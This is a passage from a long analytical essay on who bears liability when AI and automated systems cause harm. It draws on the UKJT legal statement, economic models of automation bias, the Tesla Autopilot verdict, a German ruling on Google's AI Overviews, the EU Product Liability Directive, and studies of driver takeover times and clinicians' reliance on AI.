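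*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement that both law firms discuss, is the most detailed recent account of how English law would handle these cases. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. It doesn't bind courts, but they are likely to consider it. It concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and software isn't a legal person. A deployer that replaces its reviewers with software therefore removes one way for victims to claim.

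The deployer could still have to pay more than the 20% of the harm shown in the last row of the table. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Courts would also consider how much supervision there should have been, so removing a useful control could itself count against the deployer.

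Hospitals have even less to gain, because they owe patients a duty that they can't pass on. Mishcon de Reya take the statement to mean that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI harms a patient it had a duty to protect, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI. It would then pay for the whole loss with or without a doctor in the process. Clyde & Co agree that a hospital trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming defective software, but they also expect defendants to argue that a claim fails if the doctor relied on the software reasonably. If that argument succeeded, the doctor's reasonable reliance would protect the hospital as well as the doctor, and the loss would stay with the patient unless the patient could win a case against the developer.

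In the statement, defamation law comes closest to giving firms a reason to remove a human. A firm is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI's false claim if someone reviews the output before publication. But a firm is also more likely to count as the publisher if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business, so a news site could not rely on dismissing its editors to avoid liability.

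### How the price can bring the blame back

Even when someone else pays for accidents, some of the cost can return to the developer. A hospital that expects to pay for a program's mistakes will pay less for the program. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model this mathematically in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*.

In their model, a developer with no competitors sells a program that makes predictions, and chooses its accuracy and price. A doctor might use it to predict whether a patient has cancer. She then decides how much effort to put into finding out whether an expensive treatment would help this patient if the prediction is right. She treats the patient if the program predicts cancer and she hasn't found that treatment would be pointless. Treating a patient who doesn't have cancer causes harm.

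If the doctor knows how accurate the program is and can afford to pay for any harm, making her fully liable gives the best possible result. She puts in the right amount of effort because she pays for her mistakes. The developer also has the right incentive to improve accuracy, because the more the doctor expects to pay in damages, the less she will pay for the program.

Automation bias can break this link. Once the program has predicted cancer, the value that the doctor places on finding out for certain whether treatment could help is

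α × (1 − q̃) × (1 − v) × c

where α is her share of the liability, q̃ is how accurate she thinks the program is, v is the chance that treatment would help if the patient does have cancer, and c is the harm from treating someone who doesn't. Suppose c is $100,000, v is a half, and she is fully liable. If she knows that the program is wrong 10% of the time, finding out is worth $5,000 to her. If she thinks it is wrong only 2% of the time, it is worth $1,000, so she makes too little effort.

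Moving half of the liability to the developer would reduce this further, to $500, unless the developer's response changed the doctor's mind about the program. Sharing liability can still help overall. A doctor who overrates improvements in accuracy will overpay for them, and the developer will make the program more accurate than is worth the cost. Giving the developer some liability corrects this, and the doctor makes more effort when the program is less accurate. But if she underrates improvements, the developer invests too little in accuracy, and making the developer liable might not increase that investment.

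The doctor in this model has only a limited override. She can decide against a pointless treatment, but she can't discover that the program is wrong, and she never overrules it when it classifies a patient as healthy. The result also depends on her being able to pay. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) cites earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that when users are too poor to cover the harm, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall reduces the problem. This matters for cars because few drivers could pay for a serious injury from their savings.

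### Who should pay when attention fades

The 2024 paper is instead about how much of the work to automate. Users have to step in whenever the system can't handle a situation, and when they rarely have to, they are less attentive and do more harm each time. In a numerical example, Obidzinski and Oytana also set the user's effort at 40 per intervention.

| Level of automation | Chance that the user must intervene | Expected harm per intervention | Development cost | Total cost to society | Profit if the user pays for harm | Profit if the manufacturer pays |
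|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High automation costs society least, but a manufacturer that doesn't pay for accidents makes more money from low automation. If it has to pay for them, it switches to high automation, because it then wants fewer occasions when a distracted person has to take over. The profit calculations assume a price low enough that every user buys.

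A liable manufacturer also has a reason to sell to fewer people. In the example, a quarter of users don't realise that their own inattention is dangerous, so they won't pay as much for high automation. The manufacturer can raise its price from 32 to 42, lose these users, and still increase its profit from 1 to 2. The lost users keep doing everything by hand, at a cost to society of 50 each. If development costs were a little higher, the manufacturer might abandon the product altogether.

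The example favours automation because nothing goes wrong while the system works alone. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua allow both the AI and the user to cause accidents. They find that firms may automate too much. They also find that making firms pay more than the actual harm when the AI fails in ordinary ways can reduce this, even if it also discourages safety research. A firm can respond to such a rule by giving more control back to users, but this makes people safer only if those users have time to use it.

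### Experts who check an AI's recommendations

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model a more complete override, in which an expert can check whether an AI has made something up. The expert might be a surgeon deciding whether to operate. Operating is worth V to her, but with probability q it would harm the patient by H and her reputation by d. She can first buy a recommendation from an AI, which is reliable with probability p and otherwise no better than a coin toss. She can then check the recommendation at a cost of k. If it is unreliable, the check reveals this with probability m.

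If the surgeon is liable, she checks whenever doing so is worthwhile for everyone involved taken together, because she pays for the consequences herself. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers can't see how much it has invested and so won't pay more for a better product. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, by contrast, buyers can see improvements, though imperfectly. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers could see the AI's accuracy, making the surgeon liable would work perfectly in their model too.

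If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the surgeon has less reason to check the AI's recommendations. When she follows a bad recommendation to operate, the developer compensates the patient and she loses only her reputation.

Developer liability can make a product impossible to sell. For one of their graphs, De Chiara and colleagues set V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 30%, m at 80% and k at 0.2. Suppose the AI starts out reliable only 20% of the time. A liable surgeon checks every recommendation to operate, which reduces the chance of harm to 2.4%. She gains about 0.2 on average, so the developer can charge her up to that much. If the developer is liable instead, she operates without checking, and the chance of harm is 12%. The developer then expects to pay 2.4 in damages, but the AI is worth only 1.68 to the surgeon. Even the best investment in accuracy wouldn't close the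 gap at the graph's costs, so the developer wouldn't sell the AI.

De Chiara and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that experts may refuse to use the AI. A surgeon who cares a lot about her reputation might avoid the AI and play safe because she expects that, without liability, she won't bother to check it. But at any given accuracy and price, freeing her from the patient's claim makes operating after a check more attractive. If she was willing to use the AI and check it when she was liable, she should still be willing when she isn't. The paper's equations for her choices also imply this.

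The best rule in the model changes as AI improves. With the numbers above, even a liable surgeon stops checking once the AI is right about 89% of the time, because checking would catch too few mistakes to justify the effort. Holding her liable beyond that point produces no checks, while holding the developer liable still encourages investment in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better only if it leads to checks worth making.

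Better checking also has a drawback, because a liable developer gains less from improving its AI if the surgeon will catch most of the mistakes anyway. With these numbers, the developer's return on a small improvement is 80% lower when she checks. It may therefore make a less accurate AI when the human override is very good.

### Checks that only protect the checker

One compromise is to excuse experts who check the AI's recommendation and make the developer pay instead. This would reward using the control, and it resembles professional negligence law, under which a doctor who took reasonable care isn't liable. But De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule can give experts a reason to check too much, including when the check can't change anything.

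Suppose a procedure is safe enough that a doctor would go ahead even if she knew the AI's recommendation was worthless. A check can't help the patient, but it can help her. If she checks, finds nothing and the patient comes to harm, the developer pays. If the check exposes a problem and she goes ahead anyway, she pays. She therefore gains from checking if

H × (1 − m) × (chance that the procedure causes harm) > k

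Suppose the harm would be $100,000, its probability is 1%, and a check costs her $500. A good check that catches 90% of unreliable recommendations saves her only $100 on average, so she skips it. A poor check that catches 10% saves her $900, which is more than it costs, so she runs it. The poor check is worth more to her because it is less likely to find something that would make her liable.

Under this rule, courts must be able to establish whether the expert checked and, in many cases, what she found, so records are important. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to write down why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Doing so might make a doctor reconsider a bad answer. But she could also end up pasting the same paragraph into every file, and a court would have trouble telling from the file alone whether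 she had thought about the answer.

Developers can influence these records too. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) studies medical AI that acts as a doctor and asks what courts can learn from its records of inputs, warnings, instructions and outcomes. If courts can separate the AI's errors from the disease's progress and from patients' failure to follow instructions, making the AI's owner pay for its errors works well. If they can't, a payment that punishes the AI's mistakes may also insure patients against their own carelessness. Chan uses the term "algorithmic defensive design" for developers' ability to design the record that courts will later use to decide their liability. For example, a developer could show a warning on every screen so that the log of any accident would include one.

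## Whether a manufacturer can escape by pointing to the human

A log of warnings protects a developer only if courts accept warnings in place of a safer product. American courts were debating this long before self-driving cars existed, often in cases where factory machines had crushed their operators' hands.

### Guards, warnings and careless operators

John Bexiga, aged 18, was working a punch press in New Jersey. About every ten seconds, he placed a metal disc under the ram by hand and pressed a foot pedal to bring the ram down. When he reached in to straighten a crooked disc, his foot pressed the pedal and he lost fingers on his right hand.

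In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury could find Havir liable for selling a press without a guard. Havir argued that buyers customarily fitted their own, but the court held that a manufacturer can't leave safety to the chance that a buyer will do so. An expert for Bexiga, the press operator, described a simple alternative, a pair of buttons set so far apart that the press would start only if the operator had both hands on them. The court also refused to let Havir use Bexiga's carelessness as a defence. Guards are meant to protect people from that kind of carelessness, so the duty to fit one would mean very little if carelessness excused the manufacturer.

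Courts call this kind of fault a design defect, because every press of that model has it. The most important recent case on driver assistance arose in Florida, which has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or in any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

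Suppose a company sells a packing robot with no stop button. A button would cost $300 and would avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million injury, or $1,000 of expected harm. The company would struggle to defend leaving it out. Now suppose it puts the button on a cabinet ten metres from the operator, who can't reach it if a sleeve gets caught in the machine. The injury is as likely as before, and the reasonable alternative is a button within arm's reach, so the company would have the same difficulty under the risk-utility test. It might do worse with the second robot under the consumer-expectation test, since people who see a stop button expect to be able to stop the machine.

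The company might put up a sign telling operators to keep their sleeves buttoned. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, wrote that a seller could assume people would read and follow its warnings. It changed its position in 1998. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the danger in place is no substitute. (Drug and device makers have a special rule that often lets them warn the doctor instead of the patient.)

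The company could also argue that the operator's carelessness caused the injury. But an injury can have several legal causes, and a user's act usually breaks the chain of causation between the defect and the harm only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't have been expected to foresee it. Leaving a sleeve unbuttoned isn't extraordinary, though in most states the operator's carelessness can still reduce what they recover. A company could similarly argue that its AI system acted on its own, but a California statute bars that argument.

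Manufacturers are still not liable for every injury. A Florida court must judge a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product, and the manufacturer has no duty to warn of obvious dangers. Both limits mattered a great deal when a jury had to consider a driver who wasn't looking at the road.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on a two-lane rural road. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator to go 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was trying to book a flight by phone with an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it.

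The road ended at a T-junction. The Model S detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car didn't brake or sound an alarm, and Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

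McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Nobody disputed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. A court that applied last clear chance as carmakers would like could have ended the case on those facts.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention more likely. They settled with McGee separately and sued Tesla over three missing features:

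- **Limits on where Autopilot works.** The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them turn it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs said that Cadillac's rival system already stopped drivers from doing this.
- **Better driver monitoring.** Tesla detected attention through the driver's hands on the wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel while he looked for his phone. A camera might have noticed that he wasn't watching the road.
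- **Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.** The car's emergency braking could work at up to 90 miles an hour, but Tesla said it had designed the system only for vehicles ahead in the same lane.

The monitoring evidence was particularly awkward for Tesla. After enough ignored warnings, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He had learned that he could keep using Autopilot if he pulled over and shifted into park and back into drive. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's records included all of this, but the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the feature. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought Tesla should have disabled the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts.

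McGee's understanding of the car was inconsistent. He knew that he was responsible for driving safely and that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs, but he also expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla's marketing encouraged such expectations. In a commercial released before he bought the car, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That phrase plainly describes a nominal override, though there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial.

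### Tesla's argument that the driver was the only cause

Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that none would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and about 66 seconds before the crash the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled emergency braking. Tesla added that people looked at their phones while driving long before Autopilot existed, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have done the same in an ordinary car.

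This last point is the strongest part of Tesla's case, because it is hard to prove that a driver would have watched the road if the car had monitored him better. But the plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom decided in June 2025 that a jury could find this, and that McGee's admission of responsibility didn't make him the only cause. She also rejected Tesla's claim that it had no duty to warn him. She thought the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was much less obvious than the danger of driving without looking.

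The judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, so the trial concerned the design and the warnings. In an earlier case over a fatal Autopilot crash, a jury had cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, but the plaintiffs in this case had only been standing by the road.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and, according to Hanson Bridgett, those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of the $129 million total. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

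Before the trial, Bloom had allowed the claim for punitive damages because she thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life", Fortune reported. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

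Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several of its supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for including one safety feature without others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. They also point out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

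The brief identifies a real problem, because a firm that sells no driver assistance avoids this kind of claim. If McGee had crashed an ordinary car, nobody could have sued its manufacturer for failing to keep him attentive. But it is less clear that the verdict discourages good controls among firms that sell driver assistance. A manufacturer could also reduce its liability risk by restricting the system to suitable roads and making a strikeout harder to reset. Drivers pay for these systems, so most manufacturers will probably want to keep selling them.

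Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more simply that punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, since a company can be reckless and still contribute less to an accident than someone else. Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla says that the evidence in the two cases was materially identical and that the federal court must reach the same result.

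Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers died in committee in March, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports, though its sponsor could reintroduce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

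### What the driver's share of the blame was worth

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, all of which Tesla would have owed if it had been solely at fault. The share of fault assigned to the driver, McGee, reduced Tesla's portion by about $86 million, or two-thirds, but did not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages. An appeal could change this outcome completely.

| Possible result | What Tesla would pay |
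|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| No punitive damages, and the court cuts total compensation to $69 million, as Tesla asked | $23 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | Nothing |

The driver's fault could reduce the punitive damages too. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla wants the court to calculate the cap from its 33% share of the compensatory damages, which would allow about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. On Tesla's reading, every percentage point of blame that moves to the driver lowers both the compensation Tesla owes and the cap on punitive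 damages.

In the earlier example of one system under four liability rules, a deployer preferred the effective override to the nominal one once it had to pay for more than half of the harm. That threshold came from made-up costs, so it is only a rough guide. Tesla's 33% share is below it, but with punitive damages Tesla's total bill is 188% of the compensation the jury set for the victims. If one verdict in nine came with punitive damages this large, a manufacturer with a one-third share would pay for about half of the harm on average. One verdict is too few to estimate how often that will happen. How much of the $200 million in punitive damages was for the controls is also unclear, because jurors heard evidence about Elon Musk's claims for the technology and about Tesla's handling of the crash data.

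Blaming the human protects a manufacturer much better when the human is the one suing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. If McGee had instead hit a concrete wall and suffered $10 million of harm, with the same split of fault, Tesla would pay $3.3 million in a state that only reduces damages by the driver's share of fault and nothing in a state that bars recovery by anyone mostly at fault. A firm that considered only claims by drivers would gain little from better monitoring.

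Tesla has nevertheless settled some of them, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023 while on Autopilot. The crash killed the driver and badly injured his brother in the passenger seat. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, so we can't tell how much the driver's fault reduced the payment. The passenger, who hadn't been driving, also had his own claim.

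### Google's AI summaries and the reader who can check

A firm whose product only provides information can similarly argue that a sensible user would have checked it. Google argued this in Munich after its AI Overviews, the summaries shown above ordinary search results, wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The regional court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 and granted an interim injunction, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*.

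Google argued that users could check the linked sources themselves and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that Google's system evaluates its sources and summarises them in its own words, so it produces new statements rather than pointing to other people's. A reader could understand the summary without opening any link, and nothing indicated that it might be unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

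The links resemble an override control because they let a reader correct the machine's answer. But they are almost a control in name only, since a summary saves time only for people who don't check it. More importantly, the publishers had no control at all. Like the couple standing beside the Tahoe, they depended on someone else to use it. A reader who doesn't subscribe because of a false scam warning loses very little by not checking, while the publisher loses a customer.

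This was an interim ruling by a court of first instance, and it ordered Google to stop repeating a false claim rather than to pay damages. It also leaves open what Google should change. Because the judges pointed out that nothing marked the summary as unreliable, a firm might add a disclaimer, but that would barely help the publisher if most people still read only the summary. Correcting or withholding doubtful claims about named businesses would help more.

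### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the developer. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to bring it into national law. As before, the injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

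The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a car or delivered online. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's introductory text, includes how a machine's user behaves when they lose concentration. Under the same text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider whether a product whose whole purpose is to prevent harm failed to do so, which could matter for a driver-monitoring camera sold separately.

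Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence is now much narrower for software. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains responsible for defects those updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. Suppose a carmaker learns from its logs that drivers are resetting the attention monitor with a quick glance, as the Ford's driver did in San Antonio, and could fix this overnight with an update. Under the new rules, it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the car was good enough when it left the factory.

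Claimants should also find their cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant can have it presumed by showing that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

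The presumption about safety rules could make it risky for a developer to provide an override that exists in name only. Once the AI Act's delayed duties apply, a patient could argue that a system nobody could effectively oversee breaks Article 14, and ask the court to presume that it is defective. Courts haven't yet decided whether Article 14 is the kind of safety rule that triggers the presumption. Even if it is, a hospital's failure to give its doctors enough time to oversee the system wouldn't necessarily mean that the developer had broken the rule.

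The biggest difference from Florida is that, under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to a bystander doesn't fall because someone else, such as the driver, also contributed to the harm. If the Card Sound Road crash happened in Germany with a car sold in 2027, and a court found the car defective, Angulo could claim all of his compensation from Tesla instead of 33%. Tesla could try to recover some of the money from McGee or his insurer under national law. The amounts would be far smaller than in Miami, since European courts award much less for pain and suffering and rarely award punitive damages.

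The driver's own claim would be different, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the harm. The directive works much like a rule that makes the manufacturer pay for everything when a bystander is injured. But a nominal override might still save the manufacturer money when the user is injured, unless the court concludes that someone with no usable chance to intervene wasn't at fault.

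Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. A robotaxi operator, for example, couldn't avoid these claims by making passengers accept responsibility for pressing the stop button. Developers and deployers can still agree between themselves who finally bears the cost. The directive covers only people's injuries, their psychological harm, and damage to their private property or data, so the shopkeeper whose premises an AI agent flooded couldn't use it to claim for ruined stock, and the Munich publishers couldn't use it to claim for harm to their reputations.

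Those claims depend on other national laws, which usually require proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

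A developer could have faced this presumption for failing to design a system that people could effectively oversee, and a deployer for failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions. A job applicant rejected by hiring software could have relied on either failure. Without the draft directive, she has to show under her own country's rules that better oversight would have changed the decision, and the employer may hold most of the evidence.

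## Whether people can intervene in time, and who is blamed when they cannot

A court deciding whether better oversight would have prevented a harm needs to know what people can do with an override. There is a lot of evidence about drivers, most of it from simulators.

### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments in which people took over from an automated car. Take-over time was counted from the takeover request, or from the moment a hazard appeared, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean of the 520 average times from these experiments was 2.72 seconds. In the earlier example of a car approaching cones at 25 metres a second, a driver who took that long would travel 68 of the 300 metres before doing anything.

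Average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks were different. People took 0.87 seconds when they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally take longer when they have longer to respond, so a driver who responds slowly may have been able to respond faster.

Takeover time depends partly on the interface. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a few experiments compared these directly. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.3 seconds, and drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 0.6 seconds sooner on average when they received a takeover request than when they received none. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over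 time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by about 65%, a much larger effect.

Individual drivers vary more than these averages suggest. In a simulator study at Southampton University, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing urgent was happening, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The slow drivers matter most for safety, because if a manufacturer allows only enough time for the average driver, a large share of drivers won't have taken control when the time runs out.

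Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed period suits every driver and situation. Experiments often allow distracted drivers seven seconds, which may be too short. Researchers recommend periods of five to 15 seconds, which on average leave six seconds to deal with the hazard after the driver has taken over. If the period is very long, a driver who sees no reason for the request to take over may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. Widen and Koopman's ten-second grace period is within the recommended range, but it is the same for a driver who is watching the road and one who is asleep.

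Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. The cars issued takeover requests about half a second before leaving their lanes, which is less than the fastest average response time Zhang and colleagues found. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have responded too late to keep the car in its lane.

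### How well drivers steer after taking over

A driver who has touched the wheel may still not be driving well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014, *Transition to manual*) switched off the automation while people drove along a motorway in a University of Leeds simulator. The 37 drivers analysed took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily within their lane. The automation switched off either every six minutes or after the driver had looked away for ten seconds. Drivers kept their eyes on the road more consistently after the regular switch-offs, probably because they expected them.

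In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found a shorter period. In two simulator experiments on city roads, drivers' steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds, though their heart rates took longer. The roads and measures differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gruden and colleagues also cite an experiment in which, five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers were still spending more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane. In some of their own earlier work, drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

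Drivers can still steer poorly for some time after taking back control, which is a problem for any rule that shifts responsibility at a fixed moment. A driver who takes the wheel three seconds after the car asks could have the full duty of care at ten seconds and still be weaving at 30. A court could allow for this by comparing the driver with a reasonable person who was watching a film half a minute earlier, but it would need evidence that such a person does not steer very well.

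Simulator studies may overestimate or underestimate how quickly drivers respond to a takeover request. People might respond less urgently in a simulator than on a road because they can't get hurt. But they also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen soon, whereas a real driver may have gone months without a takeover request. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars.

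### How many of a machine's mistakes reviewers catch

Doctors who check software's output usually have more time than drivers, but they are prone to automation bias. The experiment with 40 clinicians that Bauer cites was designed to measure this bias (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*). Each clinician read the same 200 knee scans twice to decide whether a ligament was torn, once with an AI's diagnosis on screen and once without, at least two weeks apart. Beforehand, they saw examples of the AI's mistakes and were told not to rely on it completely.

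Forty clinicians each read 200 scans with the AI's help, and 290 of the 8,000 readings were wrong. In 132 of these errors (45.5%), the clinician had been right when reading alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues count these cases as automation bias. All 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

The 45.5% is a share of a small number. Clinicians were wrong about 13% of the time when reading alone, the AI was wrong in about 9% of cases, and clinicians with the AI's help were wrong in fewer than 4%. The breakdown that Wang and colleagues published also lets readers calculate how often the human check succeeded. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who could see its diagnosis still gave the right answer about 67% of the time, compared with about 77% when they read the same scans alone. Seeing the wrong answer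 made them worse at catching it, but correcting about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes still counts as effective override by the definition used here.

Even the 45.5% may be slightly too high as a measure of bias. People don't always give the same answer twice, and in 0.8% of readings a clinician who had been wrong alone gave the right answer despite seeing a wrong diagnosis from the AI. Those clinicians weren't following the AI, so chance probably explains some of the changes in the other direction too.

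*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when an AI suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

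We can't compare the two experiments directly, because rating a mammogram on a scale is a different task from spotting a torn ligament. But the clinicians reading knee scans had also seen how the AI could fail, and the screen showed how confident it was in each diagnosis. Wang and colleagues suggest going further by hiding the AI's answer in the range where it misleads clinicians more often than it corrects them. By recombining the existing answers, they estimated that this would reduce automation bias by about 42%. A developer could do this without giving clinicians more time or training.

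Both experiments took place outside ordinary practice. A radiologist near the end of a long shift might check less carefully than a volunteer whose work researchers are measuring, or more carefully because a real patient could be harmed.

### Measuring how much the human contributes

A reviewer can have a formal duty to decide and still have very little effect on the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duty role responsibility and the effect causal responsibility. They propose measuring the effect based on how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's actions alone.

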